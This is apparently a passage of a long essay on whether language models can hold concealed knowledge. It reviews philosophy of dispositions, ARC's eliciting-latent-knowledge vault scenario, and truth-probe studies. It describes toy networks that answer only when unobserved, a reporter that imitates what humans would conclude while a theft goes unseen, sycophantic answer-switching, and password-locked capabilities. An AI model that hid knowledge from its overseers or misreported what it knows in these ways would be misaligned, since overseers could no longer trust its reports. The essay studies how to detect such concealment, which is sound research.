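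The packing is outside the glass, but the man's desire is inside him, and some philosophers deny that a disposition can have an internal mask. Sungho Choi imagines a glass that has the ordinary structure of a fragile one but also has an internal property that would destroy this structure if anything struck the glass. Choi holds that this glass is not fragile. By the same reasoning, a mind that always prevented itself from saying P would have no disposition to say it. In *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010), Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts masks and finks should accept internal ones too. Her example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it safely, but removing the skin would not make the berry poisonous, because it already was.

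Ashwell's view seems better for secrets, because a belief and a wish to hide it are separate states, and people often lose the wish while keeping the belief. The case is less clear for a machine whose mask cannot be lifted by any change in its surroundings. If the designers of the masked network replaced the term for being watched with a constant 10, the network would never answer, and Choi's verdict would be more tempting.

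The concealed network needs different treatment. When a is zero, h has no connection to the answers, so there is no path to block. The network therefore cannot express its knowledge in its answers. A Weather Watcher has a similar incapacity, but the network can still show what it knows by going round the ice.

### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Excuses such as a wish to hide something, or an inability to speak, have a central place in the theory of the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares beliefs to personality traits. A hot-tempered person gets angry at small provocations, cools off slowly and is easily frustrated, and being hot-tempered consists in fitting that stereotype well enough. Believing that there is beer in the fridge likewise consists in fitting a stereotype, with dispositions of three kinds:

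- Behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or saying that there is some.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty.
- Cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. The more of the relevant dispositions a person has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that the person has the belief. How closely the person must match the stereotype depends on why someone is asking.

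The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe has beer in the fridge but is stingy, so he neither offers it to a thirsty guest nor admits to having any. He still believes just as fully that the beer is there, because his stinginess excuses his behaviour. Other excuses include not understanding the question, being physically unable to answer, and a bomb that will go off if he speaks. But if Joe denies having beer and no lie, misunderstanding or outside pressure explains the denial, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise it is there.

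Schwitzgebel considers the suggestion that excused deviations differ from others in being contained. Once the guest has gone, Joe behaves like any other man with beer in his fridge, whereas someone who doesn't know about the beer will go on deviating in many situations. Schwitzgebel doubts that this adds much to the phrase "other things being equal", and relies on practised judgement to sort the cases. Critics of similar clauses in the definition of fragility complain that "it would break if struck, other things being equal" may mean only that it would break unless it didn't. Containment is still useful to someone investigating whether a system is keeping a secret, because they can test whether it behaves as though it knows when circumstances don't call for secrecy, as it should if it is hiding something.

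Some cases fall between believing and not believing. Geraldine, for example, has a teenage son who smokes marijuana. Over lunch she sincerely denies it to a friend, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Assigning her a middling degree of confidence would be wrong, since she is quite sure at lunch that he doesn't smoke and quite sure at two in the morning that he does. Schwitzgebel argues that once someone has described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

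He would probably say much the same of the concealed network. One of his patterns of partial belief is "modularized" believing, as in a driver who turns the wheel at the right moment to enter her driveway but could not say when that is. The network likewise acts on the ice but can't report it. If it wanted to hide the fact, that would excuse its answers, and it would count as fully believing. But nothing in so small a network could show that it has such a wish, so its belief would remain partial.

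### What superficialism implies for language models

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls the wider family of views superficialism. On these views, readily observable facts determine what a system believes, and its deeper architecture matters only because it supports those facts. On behaviourist versions, a creature made of solid balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it would always act like someone who does, although no such creature is physically possible. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience as part of the surface. He defends superficialism partly on practical grounds, since people care about one another's beliefs because they care what others will do, feel and conclude.

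His theory faces an obvious problem with machines, since nobody has an agreed way of telling whether they are conscious. He therefore introduces belief*, pronounced "belief-star", which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

1. Asked directly about P, it consistently answers that P.
2. It often states P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
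3. It rarely denies P or what plainly follows from P, and rarely claims not to know.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to the text ahead, it commonly states that conclusion, or enters a state that makes stating it later easier.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models of that time had no settled belief* on such matters, though they came close on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France.

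These conditions suit a candid model that is unsure of its facts much better than a secretive one. A model that uses P throughout its work but denies it whenever anyone asks fails the first and third conditions. Schwitzgebel would excuse Joe for the same conduct, and the clause "other things being equal" could excuse the model too, but someone would have to show that the model was hiding P, which requires evidence of something like a desire. In a slight variation on his nursing robot example, the robot rolls straight to the drawer with the pills in it but says that it has no idea where they are. Its movements are good evidence that it knows, whatever explains its answer.

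Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, based an experiment on the first condition. They gave models linked statements, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings", and counted how often a model that said yes to the first two also said yes to the third. Larger models tended to be somewhat more accurate and coherent, but not reliably so. The researchers acknowledge that question-answering gives only limited evidence about belief. It is even more limited for concealed knowledge, because the count excludes every case where the model denies either of the first two statements. A model that lied by denying one of them would therefore not lose marks for coherence.

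### Information indexed to circumstances

For mixed cases, Schwitzgebel advises describing the dispositions in detail and stopping there. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) offers a systematic way to describe them. In its opening example, an ordinary telephone directory and one sorted by number contain exactly the same information, but only the second lets a reader quickly answer "Whose number is 545-3899?"

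People can also remember something in a way that lets them answer one question but not another. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't say. Saying he believes that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden wrongly predicts that he can answer both questions, and denying it wrongly predicts that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of his mind has to specify which information is available to him in which circumstances. They call each kind of circumstance an elicitation condition and list the information available in each one in an access table. Together with a person's desires, the table predicts what the person will do.

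For the toy network the table looks like this.

| Elicitation condition | Idle | Concealed | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about the ice, with nobody else watching | Nothing | Nothing | Whether the ice is thin |
| Someone asks about the ice under observation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The network chooses a path | Nothing | Whether the ice is thin | Nothing |

People can also have information that they use in some tasks but cannot express in others. D.F., a patient with brain damage, could not say how a slot was tilted or turn a card to match it, but she posted the card through the slot without error when asked. She was not hiding anything; the information was available for one kind of action and not for another. A mismatch between what a system does and what it says is therefore not by itself evidence of deceit.

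The second row of the masked column has two readings. The network may lose access to the fact when someone is watching, or it may keep access and prefer to say "don't know". Since an access table predicts behaviour only in combination with desires, one could fill that cell with "whether the ice is thin" and add a desire for secrecy. Both readings predict the same answers here, but they could predict different behaviour in a richer system. If that system still had the fact under observation, it might use it to decide which other questions were safe to answer.

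A table with a separate row for every situation would just be a list of behaviour. Elga and Rayo ask for rows fine enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to remain a systematic description. This is close to Dennett's requirement that a pattern allow a shorter description of the data. Elga and Rayo also deny that access in a single row amounts to belief. The rows must together predict enough of the dispositions that people ordinarily associate with the belief, and no simple rule settles how many are enough.

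The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that some failures are failures of access. When he overlooks that his chess move allows an easy checkmate, for example, he has all the information he needs but fails to put it together. But he thinks dividing a mind into separate stores is a crude simplification. Part of this objection doesn't apply to access tables, because their rows record when information is available, not how the mind stores it.

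### Which possibilities count

The appeal to possible behaviour runs into trouble because an access table can have a row for any circumstance. If the circumstances include further training, almost any network would say that the ice is thin after enough training to say so, even one that had never received any information about ice. Every network would then "know" nearly everything. If only ordinary questions count, the standard can exclude facts that a model does encode. A model might reveal a fact only after a password of twenty pieces of text, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible passwords, so no ordinary conversation would ever contain the right one. The model would therefore not count as knowing the fact, and in general a system would count as knowing less the harder its information was to elicit.

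Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, face the same problem about what models can do, and their answer gives a natural way to distinguish changing a model's conditions from changing the model. They identify a language model with its architecture and weights. They treat the wording of the prompt, the method of drawing text from the model's probabilities, and any filter on its output as background conditions, which an investigator may vary freely. Further training changes the weights and so produces a different model. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together could not produce one, but the model would still have the ability, masked by the filter.

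They admit that this way of picking out a model is largely conventional, but Lewis's remedy for finks gives another reason for it. A test of an object's disposition must keep the internal basis of that disposition fixed, and for a network the weights are the obvious candidate. Training that teaches a network to answer is like the device that makes the dead wire live. The line is sharper for such networks than for people, whose brains change a little with every conversation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls a capability latent if researchers can bring it out by prompting or by steering (altering the activations while the network runs), and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it.

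Keeping the weights fixed is not enough, because a model can give the right answer by accident. A model told to output 57 whatever happens will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. They loosely call producing such output "trying", without implying that the model has a will. In their behavioural test for trying, the output must change when the investigator changes something relevant, such as one of the numbers, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant, such as writing "the sum of" instead of a plus sign.

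Let X be saying whether the ice is thin. The masked network passes when nobody is watching, because its answers then depend on whether the ice is thin. The concealed network never passes, but it does pass when X is choosing a path to suit the ice. The idle network gives the same output whatever the ice is like, so by the behavioural test it never tries. This is a problem for the definition, because a network that never tries also never fails when it tries, so on a strict reading it meets the condition by default.

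Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes harmful outputs rarer. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves the underlying ability intact, because suitable prompts or a little further training bring the outputs back. But if such training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech, they would want to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest borrowing a further condition from the philosophy of action, that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For the toy network, it is enough to require that it tries under at least one set of background conditions, a requirement the idle network does not meet.

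It fails every other test that leaves the weights unchanged, because none of its scores depends on h. Since a, c and m are all zero, its answers score 0, 0 and 1, while going round the ice scores 0 and crossing it scores 0.5. The results for all three versions follow.

| Test | Idle | Concealed | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask while watching | "Don't know" | "Don't know" | "Don't know" |
| Ask with nobody watching | "Don't know" | "Don't know" | Correct answer |
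| Forbid "don't know" and ask while watching | Guesses | Guesses | Correct answer |
| Compare the answer scores for thin and thick ice | No difference | No difference | Clear difference |
| Send it towards thin ice and thick ice | Always crosses | Goes round thin ice | Always crosses |
| Reverse the sign of h before it chooses a path | Always crosses | Takes the opposite decision | Always crosses |

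The third and fourth tests identify the masked network even if someone is always watching. With "don't know" forbidden, the masked network scores "yes" at 2 and "no" at −2 when the ice is thin, whereas the other two versions score both at 0. The scores would also reveal the hidden knowledge if the network drew its answers at random, as language models do. The usual method calculates each answer's probability by raising e to the power of its score and dividing by the total. Under observation, the masked network would then say "yes" about once in 8,100 answers when the ice was thin and once in 440,000 when it was thick. The idle network would say "yes" about 21% of the time in both cases.

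Harding and Sharadin suggest that learning a task with very little further training is indirect evidence that a model had the ability all along. The idle network is a counterexample, since changing a single weight makes it answer perfectly. A network without h would need much more training. So quick learning shows that a network encoded something useful, but not whether the network was hiding it or had never used it.

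We can therefore sort the toy cases correctly by fixing the weights and varying everything else, provided that the response depends on the fact and the prompt does not supply it. But this test does not show that everything a prompt could bring out is a belief. A fact that emerges after only one password in 10⁹⁴ has a single row in the access table, which on Elga and Rayo's view is too little for belief. The case for belief is stronger if the model also uses the fact elsewhere, or if something excuses its failure to express it, as in Joe's case.

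It is also much harder to establish that information is idle in a real network than in the toy network, where anyone who knows the weights can see that h has no effect on anything. An investigator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts on a large language model. If a thousand prompts fail to bring out a fact, the model may encode the fact idly, it may encode the fact but express it only in response to a prompt no one has tried, or it may never have encoded the fact.

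## First attempts to read knowledge from activations, 2021 to 2023

When many prompts fail to bring out a fact, a better question might still work. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical case where even the right question would not help, because nobody could check the answer. In this case, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault.

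### The vault and its two reporters

The system controls the vault's locks and machinery. Its predictor takes the start of the camera's video and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake will look as good to them as one that keeps the diamond safe.

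The predictor must register the theft, since it has to predict the camera's picture correctly. If the thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips, a good predictor will forecast the rip. Information about the screen therefore affects its predictions, and an interpretationist could ascribe a belief about the screen from those predictions alone. But the vault's owners want an answer in words, so they add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

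Two mechanisms would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's internal model represents the diamond's position and puts it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Predictor's internal model | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
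|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond present | Diamond present | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a fake screen | Diamond gone | Diamond present | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only situations like those in the top two rows, because people would get the last one wrong. The two reporters give identical answers on those data, so any score computed from their answers will be the same, and adding more questions of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

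The two reporters have different dispositions, since they would answer differently about the fake screen. A dispositional account can therefore classify them, which it could not do with a Weather Watcher. But the reporters are hard to test, because only someone who already knows about a hidden theft can tell whether a reporter's answer about it is right.

People could stage thefts to produce such cases. Christiano and colleagues suppose that one person runs the vault, tries to fool a second person who watches the video, and then labels the data. If the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a human could find, the operator might think of three and exploit one, while the observer thinks of three others and notices nothing. A reporter that imitated the observer would then give wrong answers in training, but one that imitated a more thorough human, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would pass.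 That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. Giving the humans AI assistants to improve their understanding only means that the reporter has to imitate a better-informed human.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that "information beyond the behavior seems necessary", and looked for ways to penalise the human simulator for how it computes its answers. For example, a penalty on computation might work because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and looking this up might take less work than reconstructing a person's reasoning. But if the predictor models the room atom by atom, translating its states into statements about diamonds could take more work than imitating a person. They found a counterexample of this sort to each penalty they proposed. Their standard is demanding, because a single conceivable failure rules out a method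 even if no actual network would behave that way.

They do not formally define "knows", but they list signs that would together make it compelling that a system knew better than it answered. The question is about something definite in the world that affects how well the system does its training task. Some feature of the system's computation varies reliably with that thing, and this correlation is part of why the system does well. They do not claim that knowledge requires any of these signs, and they say that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

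This is enough for the vault, where information about the screen plainly shapes the predictions, but it does not settle whether the knowledge belongs to the whole system or only to the predictor. The human simulator never uses the part of the predictor's model that concerns the diamond, just as the answering half of the concealed toy network had no connection to h. The vault's system could therefore act on a fact and deny it without any part of it wanting to deceive.

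### A classifier of true and false sentences

Philosophers had already imagined looking past behaviour to find out what someone believes. Putnam imagined scientists decoding brain waves, and Dennett imagined a neuroscientist reading Sam's hidden opinion of his son's paintings. In 2022 and 2023, researchers put the idea into practice with language models. They trained probes on the models' activations and offered the results as evidence of what the models believed.

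Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, guessed that a model that predicts text well would represent whether a sentence is true, because this affects what is likely to come next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to say that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to turn to the other planets. The same model may still write false sentences because it produces text one token at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", for instance, few true endings remain.

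They assembled 6,084 sentences, about half of them true, on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most came from tables, where taking a value from another row turns a true sentence such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into a false one, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small neural network that classified each sentence as true or false from the activations at one layer. They always trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning, say, which words go with true sentences about cities.

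The classifier was right on average about 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model, and 83% for the newer Llama 2 7b, at the best layer for each, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy with Llama 2 ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT itself whether statements were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, its answers were right only about 54% of the time. A classifier trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, did no better. So OPT's activations carried information about truth that its answers to these prompts did not reflect.

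Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had written, and its accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. It labelled about 70% of the sentences true, although fewer than half were. Choosing a stricter cut-off on a separate part of the data raised accuracy to about 71% at the best layer. They suspected that the classifier might label any plausible sentence as true. Some of the judges' labels were debatable. For example, they marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it is true in winter.

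This evidence falls well short of supporting the word "lying" in the title. The model asserts nothing in the main experiment because it only reads sentences other people wrote. The classifier also learned from facts about the world, whereas Dennett's neuroscientist would have learned from beliefs that Sam openly held. If the model consistently got a fact wrong, training would push the classifier towards the right answer and away from the model's opinion.

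### A probe trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that did not depend on people knowing the answers. They used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-or-no question they gave the model two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and recorded its activations for both. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe, leaving the model unchanged, so as to make the following loss small on average over all the pairs:

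loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The expression before the plus sign is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 for every text, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term, which is small only if the probe gives at least one of the two texts a low probability.

If the probe gives "Cats are mammals" 0.9 and "Cats are not mammals" 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. To answer whether cats are mammals, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.85 that they are.

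| "Cats are mammals" | "Cats are not mammals" | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The bottom two rows have the same loss, although their answers are opposite. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher score, which is always at least 50%.

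The two texts in a pair also differ in an obvious way unrelated to truth, since one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". To keep the probe from using this difference, Burns and colleagues averaged the activations for all texts with the same answer and subtracted that average from each of them.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions, on topics such as the sentiment of film reviews and common sense. The averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the same questions. A probe trained without labels was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for any general bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the unlabelled method found only part of what the activations contained.

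Burns and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on unexpressed knowledge. They began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, so that a model that imitates its context would keep giving wrong answers. Most of the models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the misleading prompt changed the model's answers without removing the information the probe used.

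This was the first good experimental evidence of a gap between a model's answers and what a probe could recover under the same prompt. It falls well short of showing that UnifiedQA hid anything, because the model answered about four in five questions correctly with an ordinary prompt, so its outputs could express most of the information. In an access table, the facts would appear in the row for ordinary questions, and some would be missing from the row for questions that follow a run of errors.

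### Levinstein and Herrmann's tests

Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), then tested whether the new methods had found truth or only something correlated with it in the examples. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers. Azaria and Mitchell's method at first worked about as well as before. Its accuracy on held-out topics ranged from 69% to 97%, and was highest on sentences about capitals, which overlapped with those about cities.

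Levinstein and Herrmann then negated many of the sentences about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A classifier that reads truth from activations should still work on these sentences, provided the model understands them. They tested some classifiers trained on unnegated sentences about other topics, and others whose training included the unnegated versions of the test sentences and negated sentences from whichever of the two topics was not being tested. The ranges below cover layers 52, 56 and 60.

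| Topic | Plain sentences | Negated sentences, trained on plain ones only | Negated sentences, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Five of the six classifiers trained only on plain sentences did worse than guessing on the negated facts. A classifier unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong about every negated sentence whose original it had classified correctly. Those five scored between 18% and chance, so "not" affected their output in some way, but they weren't reliably tracking whether the sentences were true.

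The original study was unlikely to reveal this. Azaria and Mitchell illustrated their classifier with a list of sentences that included two negated ones, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the classifier correctly gave them low scores, but a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done the same.

The unlabelled method did even worse. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on pairs of plain sentences and their negations. The probes reached very low losses, such as 0.003 at layer 56, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At layer 56 the average probability was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, because the probe had learned to detect the word "not". A probe that calls every plain sentence true and every negated one false makes both terms of the loss zero,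 but it is right about half the time.

Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but it probably failed because the probes behind the detailed figures had a hidden layer of 100 units. The subtraction removes only the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence. A linear probe, which only multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up, then has the same average score for both kinds, so it cannot put all of one kind above the dividing line and all of the other below. A probe with a hidden layer can do so if the two kinds differ in spread or shape. Levinstein and Herrmann tried many other settings without improving accuracy, though they accept that some cleverer normalisation would probably hide the negation.

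That would not guarantee that the probe found truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most prominent difference between the two halves of each pair and in effect treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge. That difference may be some other property of the text.

### Properties that pass for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann think the trouble goes deeper than these experiments. To train a classifier with labels, people need sentences on which they agree. They can't use "France is hexagonal" or a disputed claim about the minimum wage. But on a collection of uncontroversial sentences, many properties coincide with truth:

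- being true and easy to verify online
- being true and written in the style of Wikipedia
- being true or stated in textbooks
- being something the scientific community accepts
- being something that a particular person believes.

A classifier that had picked up any of these would do very well on both the training and the test sentences. If some labels were wrong, a classifier that tracked common opinion might even do better than one that tracked truth, just as the human simulator does better when people mislabel the videos.

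Training a probe without labels removes the need for sentences whose truth value people agree on, but the loss doesn't ensure that the probe measures truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any statement x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals 1. A probe could therefore satisfy the consistency term while measuring something else. Their example of P is being commonly believed. This example is slightly awkward, because when few people believe a truth, neither it nor its negation is "true and commonly believed". A probe that applied this standard to both sentences would give them both 0, with a loss of 1. To avoid the penalty, it would have to treat plain and negated sentences differently.

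The objection is stronger when the rival property is somebody's opinion. A person with a firm view on every question believes exactly one sentence in each pair. In the vault, with the fake screen in place, a probe for truth would assign a probability of 0 to "The diamond is in the room" and 1 to its negation, while a probe for what a human observer would conclude would assign the reverse. Both probes have a loss of zero. The unlabelled method therefore cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, even though it uses internal states rather than answers.

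Levinstein and Herrmann also worry about treating the probe's numbers as degrees of belief. The confidence term always rewards extreme values, as the row for 0.6 and 0.4 shows, so a model that was 60% sure would come out as nearly certain. A probe trained with labels has a different problem, which is that it may extract accurate answers from activations that play some other role in the model. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose advice about shares is always wrong. His niece could forecast the market very well by reversing it. Her forecasts would depend entirely on his advice, but they would not be his opinions, and he would still invest according to his own.

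They left open whether language models have beliefs, which they regard as a question for further experiments. Tracking the truth could well help a model predict text.

### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the early methods. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, uses Azaria and Mitchell's classifier as one of its measures of knowledge. It scores each of the four choices in a multiple-choice question and takes the highest, so it needs no cut-off. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same classifier on altered versions of its sentences and attributed the classifier's success to superficial resemblance.

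In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave a good explanation for the failure on negated sentences. They proposed that truth occupies a plane in activation space rather than a single line. One direction in the plane separates true sentences from false ones whatever their form. The other also separates them, but it reverses when the sentence contains "not".

A short calculation shows why this defeats a probe trained on plain sentences. Let A be the step from the average false sentence to the average true one among plain sentences, and N the same step among negated ones. Write G for half their sum, which is the part they share, and P for half their difference, which reverses. Then A = G + P and N = G − P. A probe that measures how far activations lie along A will separate true from false negated sentences by

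A · N = |G|² − |P|²

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If G has length 1 and P has length 0.5, this is 0.75, and true negated sentences score higher than false ones, as they should. If P has length 2, it is −3 and the order is reversed. The same probe can thus be excellent on plain sentences and systematically wrong on negated ones.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports this in a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The usual measure in such work is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means every false sentence scores above every true one. A direction fitted to plain sentences scored 0.981 on new plain sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, while the shared direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

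The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models, and they give the most detail on one with 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified nearly all new sentences of that kind correctly. Up to about layer 10, it got nearly all the negated versions wrong. In the middle layers, the direction that reverses under negation faded, and the probe began to work on both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional plane as an intermediate stage in the model's processing. Levinstein and Herrmann had looked only at late layers, so the choice of layer alone does not obviously explain their result. They also used an older model and read activations at the last word instead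 of the full stop.

Probes do much worse when the model has to work out whether a statement is true. For example, checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" against a list of five cities requires counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where comparing them is enough, scored 0.57 on the longer lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes did adequately on sums with one operation, but those trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not compare these scores with the models' own answers, so a low score may mean that a model had not computed the answer, or that it encoded the answer in a form that a linear probe at the last position could not read.

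Scores also depend on whether the model knows the facts. For 45 familiar facts that the model could reproduce, Vicidomini found that a single direction scored 0.938 and a probe free to use all the activations scored 0.989. On a set of more obscure facts, of which the model could complete only about a third, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854. The lower scores are some evidence that probes detect what a model has learned and do not simply respond to the wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined eleven models and placed correctness in a subspace of two to eight dimensions, out of at least 768.

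In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report results that are less encouraging for anyone hoping to catch a model that conceals knowledge. They worked mainly with a model of 70 billion weights and trained probes on five sorts of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own sort and did well on the others. The probes also worked on some earlier tests of deception, but they scored only about 0.55 on two new sets of lies.

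In one set, the model answered a science question and then saw it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to that answer as lying to please the user. Some switches may have been honest, since a doctorate in mathematics is a reason to defer to someone about mathematics, and a probe that detected no lie in those cases would have been right. In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies. A probe that still tracked truth would have scored near 0 on this set. A score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction to pretend interfered with the probe's reading.

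A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one, so the activations did contain a direction that worked for all of them. The first five directions that Ying and colleagues extracted, each at right angles to the others, all did well on every kind. But finding them required labelled examples of the lies that the earlier probes had missed, and someone who suspects a new kind of deception will not have such examples.

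The model may also not rely on the general direction, the one that is easiest to read everywhere. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along directions specific to one kind of truth, it became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that steering and erasing its own directions affected the models it examined, so Ying and colleagues' general direction may be an exception. If it is not, a probe can read truth most reliably from information that the model barely uses.

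## What an internal pattern must do to count as a belief

Even a very accurate probe, then, cannot show by itself that a model believes anything. The pattern it finds must meet some further condition, and Dennett's test of a real pattern, that it shortens the description of some data, suggests one. Dennett's data were people's behaviour. With a neural network, researchers can also record the activations and the effects of changing them, and a pattern that is real in one of these sets of data may be missing from another.

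### Three ways to apply Dennett's test

The simplest way to test whether an internal pattern counts as a belief is the encoding test, which treats the network's activations as the data and counts a belief as real if mentioning it shortens a description of them. In the intervention test, researchers change an activation while the network is running, and the ascribed belief has to predict what happens next. In the output test, they leave the network unchanged, and the belief has to predict the network's ordinary outputs.

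All three versions of the toy network contain the unit h, whose activation is +1 when the ice ahead is thin and −1 when it is thick. Suppose a network is given 900 stretches of ice, half thin, in random order. Recording h's activations takes 900 bits, but someone who already knows which stretches were thin needs only the rule that h is +1 for thin ice and −1 for thick. Every version therefore passes the encoding test, including the idle one, in which h has no effect on anything.

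Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin before each stretch and sets h to +1 for heads and −1 for tails, whatever the ice is like. The concealed network goes round after every head and crosses after every tail. Listing its choices takes 900 bits, but someone who has a record of the tosses and assumes that the network treats +1 as thin ice needs almost none. The idle network crosses every time, so the record of the tosses doesn't shorten the description of its choices.

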